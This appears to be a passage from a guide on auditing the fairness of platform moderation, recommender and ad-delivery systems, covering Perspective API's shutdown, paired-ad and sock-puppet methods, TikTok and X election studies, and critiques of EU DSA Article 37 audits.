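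The audits of the five services, AutoMod and the seven moderation systems used only English, and results in other languages can be very different. According to the 2026 review by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. It also rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. To find such problems, fluent speakers need to write and label the test examples. Translating an English test set isn't enough, since slurs and insults rarely translate exactly.

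### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw will close Perspective API after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw gave falling demand for a separate tool as one reason. The company stopped taking requests for access after February and won't help users move to another tool.

The closure matters because many people relied on Perspective API. In 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users have included *The New York Times*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 241 research papers that used or studied it. In some, researchers used it to label data, trained models on those labels, and then tested the models with Perspective API again. A model that had learned Perspective API's biases would score well on such a test.

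Repeating an audit was already difficult because Jigsaw updated the model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, reducing the number of toxic prompts by 49%. An auditor comparing results from different years could easily have mistaken an update for a change in online behaviour.

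After December, nobody will be able to repeat an audit of Perspective API, because the service is closing. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still check old results and compare new classifiers with it. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts themselves, some of which may no longer be available. Researchers also can't use it for new word-swap tests, because those require scoring new sentences. Auditors with their own test sets should run them before the service closes and save the scores, the dates and the exact texts.

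None of the obvious replacements for Perspective API is ideal for repeat audits. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the underlying model without changing its name. Detoxify, a popular open-source classifier, can stay the same for years, but it covers only seven languages to Perspective API's 18, and its training on Jigsaw's data shaped what it labels as toxic. Open models such as Llama Guard let auditors supply their own policy, but a small change to the policy's wording can change the results. An open model is usually the better reference point, provided the auditor saves a copy of the model and the exact policy text.

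Websites that used Perspective API will also have to choose a new classifier or do without one. Past audits of Perspective API reveal little about how a replacement treats different groups, so each site should test its new classifier, at the threshold the site plans to use, before relying on it.

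## Testing a recommender or ad delivery system from outside

Ranking has no single correct answer. Meßmer and Degeling point out that even a chronological feed isn't neutral. It favours people who post often, for example.

An auditor who finds a gap in exposure between groups still has to work out how much of it the platform caused. Users contribute to the gap through what they follow and watch, advertisers through whom they target, and creators through what they post. If few women see an ad for lumber jobs, the employer may have excluded women, or cosmetics firms may have outbid the employer for ad space shown to them.

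### Four ways to isolate the platform's part

Sock-puppet audits replace users' choices with scripts. The auditor creates accounts that differ in one trait, such as which party's videos they watch, and gives them all the same amount of activity. Software scrolls through each feed and records every post and its position. The auditor then labels the posts and compares the accounts. The results show how the platform responds to a known pattern of behaviour, but not what real people see, because few people behave like a script.

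In a data donation audit, the auditor recruits people from each group, collects recordings of their feeds or exports of their data, and compares what the groups saw. These feeds are real, but they partly reflect whom the volunteers chose to follow. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of accounts' visibility on Twitter before it became X, describes what users saw without separating the algorithm's effect from users' preferences. Also recording each volunteer's chronological feed at the same moment helps separate the two.

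A browser extension can also reorder a feed by scoring the posts the platform has sent and rearranging them before the volunteer sees them. The auditor randomly assigns volunteers to the original or the altered order and surveys both groups. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues did this on X in 2024 with 1,256 volunteers over ten days. Showing people fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents made them about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. This design measures how a different ranking would affect people, without the platform's permission. But it can't explain the platform's own ranking or restore posts the platform never sent, and it rarely works in phone apps.

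Paired ads require neither fake accounts nor volunteers, only an advertiser's account and some money.

### How paired ads work

1. Write two ads that differ only in the feature under test, such as the job on offer.
2. Upload a list of people to target. Platforms don't report the race of those who see an ad, but they do report location, so the auditor takes Black voters from one set of regions and white voters from another, using public voter records.
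3. Run both ads at the same time, with the same budget, audience and goal.
4. Use the location report to work out what share of each ad's viewers were Black.
5. Repeat with the regions swapped, in case people in one place simply like one of the ads more.

If s₁ and s₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people each ad reached, and s the share for both ads combined, the test is:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

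A Z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. The test compares the two shares with each other, not with 50%, so it shows no skew if both ads reach an audience that is 60% Black, perhaps because fewer white people were online that day. Rival advertisers and the time of day affect both ads equally, so a difference between their audiences must come from how the platform handled the ads' content.

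Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) developed this method on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization*, spending more than $8,500 on ads. They first showed that an ad's budget affects who sees it, so the budgets have to match. The same ad's audience was over 55% male at the lowest daily budgets and under 45% male at the highest, probably because women cost more to reach.

They then ran ads for 11 kinds of job, targeting the same audience with the same bidding strategy. In the most extreme cases, the people who saw the ads were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Housing ads reached audiences that ranged from 51% to 72% Black.

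To test whether Facebook's system was only learning from users' clicks, the team made ads with pictures that were 98% transparent, so people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. When the ads were targeted at all US adults, those with hidden pictures stereotypically of interest to men reached an audience that was about 58% male, compared with 44% for those stereotypically of interest to women. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook must have classified the images automatically and predicted who would be interested.

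### Ruling out qualifications

A platform can also argue that a skewed audience reflects differences in qualifications. US employment law lets advertisers prefer people with the qualifications a job requires, and more men than women may have experience in the lumber industry. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) rules out this explanation by pairing jobs that have similar requirements but different workforces. Delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart requires similar qualifications, but 98% of Domino's drivers are men, while more than half of Instacart's are women. Qualifications therefore can't explain why a platform shows the Domino's ad to more men.

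They ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn:

| Job | Employer with more men | Employer with more women | Significant skew on Facebook | Significant skew on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's | Instacart | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia | Netflix | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive | Reeds Jewelers | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3, barely, and in the opposite direction |

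Facebook's skew matched the existing workforces every time. It shrank but didn't disappear when the auditors asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of the people most likely to apply, so the advertiser's choice of goal explains only part of the skew.

The LinkedIn result is weaker than it looks. In one run, 54% of the people known to have seen the Instacart ad were women, compared with 49% for the Domino's ad. The 95% interval for that gap runs from about −1 to 12 points, so the run can't rule out a sizeable skew. The auditors needed locations to infer gender, and LinkedIn withheld them for more than 40% of the people who saw those two ads.

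Meta later changed how it delivers housing, job and credit ads. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) also used paired campaigns to test this fix in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. The change didn't cover education ads. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) paired for-profit colleges that have many Black students with public universities that have few. All the schools offered online degrees, and none was very selective. The table shows how much larger the Black share of the audience was for the for-profit college's ad than for the public university's, in percentage points, first with the original regions and then with the regions swapped.

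| Pair | Neutral ads | Ads like the schools' own |
|---|---|---|
| Strayer and Colorado State | 6, 7 | 10, 11 |
| American InterContinental and Fort Hays State | 3, 2 | 12, 13 |
| Monroe and Arizona State | 4, 5 | 9, 12 |

Every gap except the two-point one was statistically significant. The neutral ads showed a campus or logo, while the realistic ones showed students, usually Black students for the for-profit colleges and white students for the public ones. Meta's system amplified the racial cue in those images. The ads can matter a great deal to the people who see them, because several of the colleges, including DeVry, had faced lawsuits or fines over deceptive marketing. An ad for DeVry reached an audience that was 52% Black, compared with 44% for the paired Colorado State ad.

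The control for qualifications is less convincing here than it was for delivery drivers. The two colleges differ in reputation, and Black users may be more familiar with Strayer and so more likely to click. The study therefore shows that Meta's system delivered similar opportunities unequally by race, but not that it used race to do so. American law may not require proof that it did, because under the doctrine of disparate impact, an unequal outcome can be enough to make the company justify its practice.

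### TikTok before the 2024 election

For organic content (posts that nobody paid to promote), auditors rely more on sock puppets. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues created 21 accounts a week from late April to early November 2024 for *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. PsyPost reported in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* that the accounts appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia and had ages from 22 to 24.

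Each partisan account spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. A control group in Georgia skipped the first day. TikTok blocked some accounts and others failed, so only 323 of the 567 runs were usable. Those runs produced about 284,000 recommendations. Three language models read the transcripts and labelled the political videos by majority vote.

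TikTok showed Republican accounts about 11.8% more content from their own side than it showed Democratic accounts from theirs. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content from the other side than Republican accounts did. When TikTok recommended videos from Donald Trump's official account to these partisan accounts, 27% of the recommendations went to Democratic accounts. For Kamala Harris's videos, 15% went to Republican accounts.

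Differences in popularity explained little of TikTok's Republican skew. The team tested this by simulating 48 recommenders that chose videos in proportion to likes, comments, followers and similar measures. None produced a Republican skew as large as TikTok's, and most skewed towards Democrats. The best combination of the four measures on which Republican videos did better explained only 5.7% of the gap.

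However, the simulations couldn't include watch time, which may be the most important measure. Meßmer and Degeling note that recommenders like TikTok's rely heavily on it, and outsiders can't see it for each video. The skew came mainly from videos attacking the other party, and anti-Democratic ones were the most likely to reach the opposing side's accounts. If viewers watched those attacks to the end more often, a system that ranked by watch time could produce the same skew without taking party into account.

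Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that, to explain their findings, a hidden measure would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as the four visible measures combined, which they consider unlikely. But the visible measures favoured Republican videos only slightly, so an advantage 9.4 times as large may still be plausible.

Fewer than a quarter of the distinct videos in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* had an English transcript, though the team found a similar partisan mix in a sample of the rest. The team also registered its analysis plan only shortly before data collection ended. But it had found a left-leaning skew on YouTube in 2023, so its approach doesn't always produce a rightward result.

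### X and the missing baseline

About half the posts in X's "For You" feed come from accounts the user doesn't follow. A chronological feed contains none of these posts, so it can't serve as a baseline for them. In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) used balanced accounts, which followed both sides equally, as the baseline. They ran 120 accounts in four groups of 30: left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced, and neutral accounts that followed nobody. They collected posts four times a day between 2 October and 19 November 2024, without clicking on any, and gathered 9.79 million posts in total. They gave more weight to posts near the top of the feed.

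They measured amplification by comparing how often a person's posts appeared per 1,000 posts in partisan and balanced feeds:

amplification = (appearances in partisan feeds + 1) ÷ (appearances in balanced feeds + 1) − 1

Someone who appears five times per 1,000 posts in left-leaning feeds and three times per 1,000 in balanced ones has an amplification of (5 + 1)/(3 + 1) − 1, or 50%. Adding 1 to each rate avoids dividing by zero when someone never appears in the balanced feeds.

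Both sides saw more of their own. Amplification averaged 37% for the people whom X promoted in left-leaning feeds and 30% in right-leaning ones, so on this measure X reinforced the left slightly more. The neutral accounts gave a different picture:

| Accounts X showed most to neutral users | Right-leaning share of exposure | Left-leaning share |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 30.2% | 12.9% |
| Top 50 | 35.3% | 22.3% |
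| Top 100 | 31.4% | 20.8% |

This default lean to the right is easy to over-interpret because the neutral accounts had no baseline. If right-leaning users posted more that autumn, or got more likes, a system that shows newcomers whatever is popular would also lean right. The 30 neutral accounts were also nearly identical and drew on the same pool of posts, so they provide much less independent evidence than 30 different users would.

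The 2026 audit that used AI agents is better evidence of X's own contribution, because it compared algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found a rightward shift for users on both sides. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* cites an earlier study that also found a small but consistent skew towards right-leaning authors in Twitter's algorithmic feed.

### When a political skew is unfair

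Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish four ways a recommender could respond to a user's politics. It could keep the user's mix of content as it is, push each party's users equally towards their own party, push one party's users harder than the other's, or move everyone towards the same party. Only the last two treat the parties differently, and both can result from a rule that doesn't refer to politics.

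The clearest evidence of unfair treatment would be a platform showing a post to fewer people because of the post's politics, when the same viewers respond equally to another post that it shows more widely. If a skew disappears when auditors compare posts with equal engagement, the skew probably comes from users' behaviour. Outsiders can make this comparison only with public measures such as likes. By this test, the TikTok study gives a reason to demand the company's watch-time data, but it doesn't prove partisan favouritism. The evidence from X's neutral accounts is weaker, since nobody measured the supply of posts.

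A platform can't fully excuse skewed results by pointing to user engagement, because it decides which reactions count. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports on research into posts designed to make people angry. X's formula rewards posts that are likely to get replies, including angry ones. If Democrats on X argue with their opponents more often than Republicans do, the formula will show them more posts they hate, even without a rule that targets Democrats. X could reduce that harm by giving replies less weight. Under the DSA, a very large platform has to assess negative effects on elections and civic debate whether or not it intended them.

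### Do some creators get less reach?

The best evidence that a platform limited some creators' reach because of who they were comes from leaked TikTok rules, which the German news site netzpolitik.org published in 2019. The rules required moderators to restrict videos by people who seemed disabled, supposedly to protect them from bullying. TikTok acknowledged the policy and said it had been wrong. The following year, it apologised for a glitch that had affected Black Lives Matter hashtags.

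The evidence in the 2025 dispute over LinkedIn is much weaker. That November, women reported that their posts got far more views after they changed the gender on their profiles to male. Two entrepreneurs, Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, had earlier asked two men to post the same text as they did. Gallop said her post reached 801 people while one man's reached 10,408, although the women together had more than 150,000 followers and the men about 9,400. LinkedIn replied that its systems don't use gender, age or race to decide how visible a post is, and that differences in reach between individual posts don't by themselves show bias.

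LinkedIn is right about the comparison, because the people who posted the same text had different followers and posting histories, and reach can differ enormously from one post to the next. Changing the gender on a profile is a better test because the person stays the same, but some women also changed their writing style, and those who saw their reach jump had more reason to report it.

LinkedIn's reply doesn't settle the question either, because a model that never receives gender can still learn to favour topics or writing styles more common among men. The 2021 audit tested job ads, so it doesn't settle the question.

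To test properly whether a creator's listed gender affects reach, auditors would recruit several hundred creators, write their posts in advance, and randomly choose the weeks in which each profile lists a different gender. Controlled audits of reach by race, disability or language seem to be rare. Outsiders can count a post's views but not how many people the platform could have shown it to.

### What published code lets an auditor check

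An auditor could partly check a claim like LinkedIn's statement about gender in published code, which shows a system's declared inputs, fixed rules and order of steps. Twitter's 2023 release, for example, showed that the system finds posts by strangers through records of who follows and engages with whom. It ranks them with a neural network of about 48 million parameters and then applies filters, as Ye and colleagues describe. An auditor can search such code for a rule that penalises one party or an input called "gender".

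The code doesn't show what the network has learned, and without the ranking weights it doesn't show which of two posts would rank first. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, while the chances for post B are 4% and 3%. If a like is worth 1 point, the order depends on how many points a reply is worth.

| Value of a reply | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
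|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | A |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.19 | B |

X published the value of a reply in August 2026, but an auditor can use it to answer that question only if they also know the predicted chances, which depend on the trained model and on data about the viewer. The auditor also needs evidence that X runs the published code.

Code is still useful for deciding what to test. For example, an auditor could test how much the blue checkmark affects X's ranking by recruiting creators without one, buying it for a randomly chosen half, and measuring how much their reach changes.

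## Judging the yearly audits that EU law requires

Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large platform and search engine to hire an outside firm at least once a year to check whether it complies with the act. These firms can ask to see the system itself, while auditors without a contract have to infer how it works from test accounts and paired ads. Platforms have published the firms' audits since late 2024, but none of the firms appears to have measured whether a platform's moderation or ranking treats one group or language worse than another.

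### What Article 37 requires

The audit requirement covered 25 services in 2025, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Two, Temu and XNXX, had not published a report by December 2025. Services have so far had to produce their first report the year after the Commission designated them, so the first reports for ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit should appear in 2027. Smaller platforms also have to publish figures on their moderation, but nobody has to check those figures.

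Delegated Regulation 2024/436 (the "audit regulation"), which the Commission adopted in October 2023, sets out the details. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that an auditor can't have sold the platform non-audit services in the previous 12 months, can't tie its fee to the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor also needs expertise in risk management and technology. Several firms can pool their expertise, but each has to be independent.

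On paper, the auditor has very broad access. The platform must give it access to data, documents, IT systems, testing environments, premises and staff. This should include classifier scores and any fairness tests the company has run. The platform may not interfere with the auditor's choice of samples. The auditor must make the samples representative and consider how the service affects vulnerable groups. It must also reach "reasonable assurance", meaning high but not absolute certainty.

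The audit regulation requires auditors to analyse algorithmic systems, but they have to test them only if they have "reasonable doubts" after that analysis. Outside evidence, such as a regulator's report, can create those doubts. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, argues that there was already so much research and reporting on recommender systems that an auditor could hardly avoid having doubts about them. Auditors may also run tests when they have no doubts.

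For each obligation, the auditor gives one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion issues a disclaimer of opinion and has to explain why.

If the audit result is not fully positive, the platform has a month to write an implementation report. It can reject a recommendation if it explains why and describes what it will do instead to comply.

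### Where fairness comes in

The DSA sets no limit on how far error rates may differ between groups. An auditor could still investigate fairness under several of the obligations it has to check:

| Article | What the platform must do | What an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4) | Enforce its rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights | Recheck a sample of decisions about each group's posts |
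| 15(1)(e) and 42(2)(c) | Publish indicators of the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation, with accuracy broken down by EU language | Recalculate the error rates in several languages |
| 34 | Assess risks to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination | Ask for every internal comparison between groups, and repeat one |
| 35 | Reduce those risks | Measure a known gap before and after the fix |

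A contracted auditor is well placed to run these tests because it could itself draw the sample of Romanian and German posts described in the earlier example, without applying to a regulator.

### What auditors checked instead

According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The reviews of the first two rounds describe no comparison of error rates or reach between groups, and the closest they come is a check for missing figures. In the 2025 reports, KPMG counted three negative opinions and seven with comments on Article 42(2), partly because some platforms hadn't published accuracy indicators for each language. This check is useful, but it doesn't show whether a classifier works worse in Maltese than in German.

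No auditor gave a negative opinion in 2025 on Article 14(4), which requires platforms to enforce their rules objectively. According to KPMG, auditors' opinions on this article rested mostly on processes and controls covered under other articles. A positive opinion therefore doesn't mean that anyone rechecked whether the platform had removed the right posts.

Auditors also let platforms define what compliance means. In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the law's wording as its criterion and added "management's definition" where available. For example, the DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and Facebook defined that as seven violations in a year. EY's contract with Meta stated that EY would not give legal interpretations. Holznagel found no case in the Facebook audit where EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

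The audit regulation partly encourages this, because it directs auditors to base their criteria on information from the platform, including the platform's own benchmarks. Holznagel counters that these benchmarks can provide a way to measure something but can't determine what the law means, since Article 37 requires an audit of compliance with the DSA. Large audit firms had warned the Commission that leaving the criteria open would make audits hard to compare.

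Testing was limited, although many reports mention "substantive testing". In auditing, the term means examining records or outcomes directly instead of relying on the company's internal controls. It can be as simple as looking at a few screens. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of complaints about illegal content, EY said it inspected "a submission" and found that Facebook had automatically sent a confirmation. Holznagel found no sign of large-scale tests, such as sending a platform many complaints and recording what it did with them.

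The audits of recommender systems varied more. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared how auditors checked the settings that let users change what a recommender shows them. YouTube's auditor compared recommendations before and after changing the settings, while Facebook's auditor seems to have worked mainly from documents and sample changes. The YouTube test was better, but it could show only whether a setting worked, not whether the recommender gives some creators less reach.

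Some positive opinions came with very little evidence. The DSA bans ads based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. YouTube's auditor said it had confirmed that YouTube tells minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure or method. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok's auditor gave negative conclusions where it admitted that it lacked evidence, such as on changes to the recommender. Other auditors reached positive conclusions about systems that were just as hard to verify, so comparing only the grades would penalise the more candid audit.

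At least one audit set a good example. Deloitte applied Zalando's methods to the company's internal data and got different numbers from those in Zalando's transparency report, as Zornetta describes. An auditor could check a platform's error rates in each language the same way, but it would also need fluent speakers to judge the posts again.

On systemic risks, auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process. At least three recommended clearer policies on when to assess the risks of a new feature. None of the three said that a particular feature should have been assessed before launch, a finding that would have required them to judge the feature itself.

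The most important limitation for fairness is that many auditors state near the front of their reports that they give no assurance about the platform's algorithms. In its YouTube audit, EY warned that algorithms may contain their programmers' biases and favour certain results, and it therefore gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn. A platform can't fairly cite a positive opinion from such an audit as evidence that its algorithms are unbiased, because the auditor expressly declined to give that assurance.

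### X changes its auditor

X's first audit was much more critical. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its management of systemic risks, but X's auditor, FTI Consulting, still judged whether X met its obligations in that area. In August 2024 it gave negative opinions on X's compliance with Article 34(2), which lists what a risk assessment must consider, and Article 35(1), which requires platforms to reduce the risks.

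FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but didn't produce it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but limits their reach. X treated this policy purely as a safeguard, but FTI thought X should also have considered whether it created risks.

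FTI came closer than other auditors to examining unequal treatment. It saw too little evidence that X enforced its rules objectively, and thought X's processes made uneven enforcement unavoidable for accounts with many followers or certain checkmarks. It recommended consistent enforcement for all accounts.

X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) rejected that recommendation. X argued that context matters and that posts by large accounts spread further, so moderators need to prioritise them. It added that paying users are subject to the same rules and that it had suspended many such users. Wider reach is a good reason to review large accounts sooner, but not to judge them differently. The number of suspensions is weak evidence of equal treatment without figures on how often X punished other accounts for the same violations.

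X also refused to act on FTI's findings about systemic risk. Albert reports that X cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. Among the 19 services with two rounds of audits, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The law allows this, and X may have had reasons unrelated to the findings, such as cost.

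The opinions changed considerably, as the table shows. The last column comes from BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025).

| Obligation | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce rules objectively, Article 14(4) | Positive with comments | Positive |
| Publish moderation figures, Article 15(1) | Negative, partly because X gave no error rates | Positive |
| Consider the listed risk factors, Article 34(2) | Negative | No opinion |
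| Reduce systemic risks, Article 35(1) | Negative | No opinion |

For Article 14(4), BDO defined acting in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" as acting in accordance with X's policies. It asked X about its enforcement and read X's published rules and terms of service, but it doesn't list any check of individual decisions. X had refused to change its enforcement in response to FTI, so it probably got the better grade because the test was easier.

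The positive opinion on Article 15(1) is harder to interpret. BDO lists 11 checks of X's transparency report, none of which mentions error rates, although the legal text BDO used as its criterion requires the transparency report to include them. BDO's report doesn't show whether X has added them since FTI's audit. BDO also rated X "positive" on Article 14(1) while writing that X had "partially complied", which suggests careless drafting.

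BDO considered 75 obligations. It gave 51 a positive opinion, with or without comments. Another 14 hadn't come up during the year, so it assessed only the design of X's processes for them. It gave no opinion on the remaining 10 because the Commission was investigating them.

BDO's overall opinion was "negative", even though it gave no negative opinion on any individual obligation. It said the overall opinion would have been "positive with comments" without the ten obligations it couldn't judge. Facebook and Instagram were in a similar position that year, but their auditor gave no overall opinion. A headline such as "X fails its audit" would therefore be misleading for 2025, though reasonable for 2024.

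FTI was more willing to criticise its client, but its audit had weaknesses too. According to Chapman, FTI lacked the resources to carry out the substantive testing it had planned on X's recommender. FTI also found that X complied with the rules on researchers' access to public data. The Commission reached the opposite conclusion in its preliminary findings and later fined X partly over that access.

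### Should an investigation stop an audit?

BDO was following common practice. In 2024, EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because of Commission investigations, and KPMG did the same for several of TikTok's. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress all received disclaimers on systemic risk in 2024.

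The auditors mainly argue that the Commission may have important evidence they haven't seen. BDO added that it had not received enough documentation of the Commission's reasons or criteria, so it couldn't identify all the risks or design suitable tests. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. FTI's finding on researchers' access shows that such a contradiction can happen.

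Holznagel replies that Article 37 contains no exception for obligations under investigation. Auditors can't blame a lack of cooperation, since EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. They can't cite confidentiality either, because the law lets platforms remove sensitive passages from the published version. A platform's right not to incriminate itself might be a better argument, but that right is limited for companies, and the auditors didn't invoke it.

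The audit regulation also undermines the auditors' position. If outside evidence can create the "reasonable doubts" that make tests compulsory, a formal investigation should lead to more testing. An auditor worried about contradicting the Commission could still run the tests, publish the results, and note that the Commission might have other evidence. Those results would matter more to a fairness audit than the legal opinion.

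The Commission had not formally addressed the practice by the end of 2025. Investigations can last for years, and appeals could add several more. Until they end, the risk assessments of some of the largest social networks could go without an auditor's opinion.

### Better grades in 2025, and the first reports from 2026

The second round of audits appeared to go better than the first. Across 23 reports, KPMG found that the share of negative opinions on individual obligations fell from 11% to 6%, while the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG describes this as steady improvement.

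KPMG's summary includes its own audits, and it counts opinions without checking whether they were justified. The percentages also leave out obligations on which auditors gave no opinion. When X replaced its auditor FTI with BDO, the negative opinions on X's systemic risks disappeared from the count, although nobody had found that X had fixed the problems. One platform can't explain the whole fall in negative opinions, but X's case shows how grades can improve without any change in how platforms treat users.

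The overall opinions are even less informative, because a negative opinion on any one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A negative overall opinion can reflect one late notification or a serious failure to assess discrimination. In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received one. If an auditor judges 60 obligations and each has an independent 6% chance of a negative opinion, the chance of at least one negative is 1 − 0.94⁶⁰, or about 98%.

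Even the counts of audit results are unreliable. KPMG reports that Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in 2024, whereas Zornetta's table shows no non-compliance for 11 services. Her table also shows no partly compliant obligations for X, although X's reply lists several "positive with comments" opinions. In the first round, few reports had a summary table covering every obligation, so reviewers probably had to classify some results themselves. A particular grade is best checked in the original report.

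In the 2025 audits, about a third of the opinions on Article 34(1), the basic duty to assess systemic risks, were positive, 45% were positive with comments, and 5% were negative. Auditors gave no opinion in 18% of cases. They also began checking commitments under the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, where KPMG found broad compliance but uneven results on removing content. Neither set of results shows whether platforms protect some groups better than others.

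Platforms had not published all of the 2026 reports by 1 December. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that child safety dominated the early ones. They tracked age checks, generative AI, scams and the EU's guidelines on minors across 12 services, but did not track discrimination.

An auditor can still challenge its client's reasoning, as FTI did in a 2026 audit of Pornhub. Pornhub argued that site-wide age verification would push users towards less safe sites and endanger their privacy. FTI disagreed and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. An auditor could likewise challenge a platform's claim that its classifier treats all languages equally, provided the auditor had tested the claim.

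### Questions to ask about any of these reports

1. Which obligations have no opinion? If Articles 34 and 35 are among them, the audit gives no verdict on how the platform handles the risk of discrimination.
2. Whose definition did the auditor use? If "objective" enforcement means following the platform's policies, the audit can't show whether those policies are fair.
3. What did the auditor actually do? "Inquired" usually means that it asked staff, and "inspected" that it looked at documents, code or a screen. "Re-performed" means that it carried out the procedure itself, which is generally stronger evidence.
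4. How many decisions did it check, in which languages and over what period? Without sample sizes and error rates, readers can't tell whether the audit could have detected a disparity.
5. Does the auditor decline to give assurance on algorithms? The statement is often under "inherent limitations", well away from the opinions it affects.
6. Did the auditor ask for the platform's internal comparisons between groups? Facebook's civil rights auditors never saw the company's data on who was targeted by hate speech. An Article 37 auditor has a legal right to such data, so a report that doesn't mention asking for it leaves an obvious gap.
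7. What changed since last year? A better grade is more convincing if the auditor and the criteria stayed the same and the platform can point to a specific fix.
8. Which recommendations did the platform reject, and why? The answers are in the implementation report, which platforms publish separately.

The news site Tech Policy Press built the free DSA Reports Library, which makes it easier to compare reports from different years. Its search finds only exact words, so someone looking for evidence on fairness may need to search for "discrimination", "bias", "error rate" and the names of particular languages. The library can miss text in tables and scanned pages, so an auditor may have covered a subject even if a search for it finds nothing.

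## How results are reported, and how to read them

A usable fairness report contains every item in the table below, including the sample sizes and error rates that many yearly DSA audits leave out. The entries are invented. They complete the earlier example of a classifier that may wrongly flag more Romanian posts than German ones.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | The platform's hate speech classifier. The platform says it made no changes during the period. |
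| Dates | Posts from January to March 2026, which the auditors judged again in September |
| Policy | The hate speech policy in force in those months, attached in full |
| Groups | Romanian and German posts, by the platform's own language label, which the auditors checked on 200 posts per language |
| Source of correct labels | Three fluent speakers per post, by majority vote. A second version counts every disputed post as violating. |
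| Threshold | 0.9, the platform's own |
| Counts | 1,500 flagged and 1,500 unflagged posts per language, from 10,000 flagged Romanian posts out of 1 million and 20,000 flagged German posts out of 2 million |
| Gap and interval | False positive rates of 0.305% for Romanian and 0.153% for German, a gap of 0.152 points (95% interval 0.122 to 0.182) |
| Tests that found nothing | Share of appeals that succeeded: a gap of 1 point (95% interval −4 to 6) |
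| Missing data | The platform had deleted the scores of 3% of the posts |
| Funding | A university grant, with no money from the platform or its competitors |
| Company's response | Printed in full, with the auditors' reply |

The gap is only 0.15 percentage points, but the Romanian rate is twice the German one, so the report should give the two rates as well as the gap. If it also gives the counts, readers can check the arithmetic.

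Readers need to know about tests that found nothing so they can correct for multiple comparisons, but auditors are often tempted to leave these tests out. Readers also need the confidence intervals to see what differences the audit can't rule out. In this example, it can't rule out that appeals succeed 6 points more often in one language than in the other.

### Notice, test data and redaction

Outside auditors generally don't have to show a platform their findings before publication, though the terms of a research tool may require it. Giving notice gives the company a chance to point out factual mistakes, such as a test of a model it had already retired. If the audit found spellings that get slurs past a filter, the company can fix the filter before trolls read about them. But notice also gives the company time to threaten a lawsuit, or to change the system and then say the findings are out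 of date.

A reasonable compromise is to finish collecting and saving all the data, then send the company the findings and give it two to four weeks to respond. The auditor should correct factual errors but not give the company a veto.

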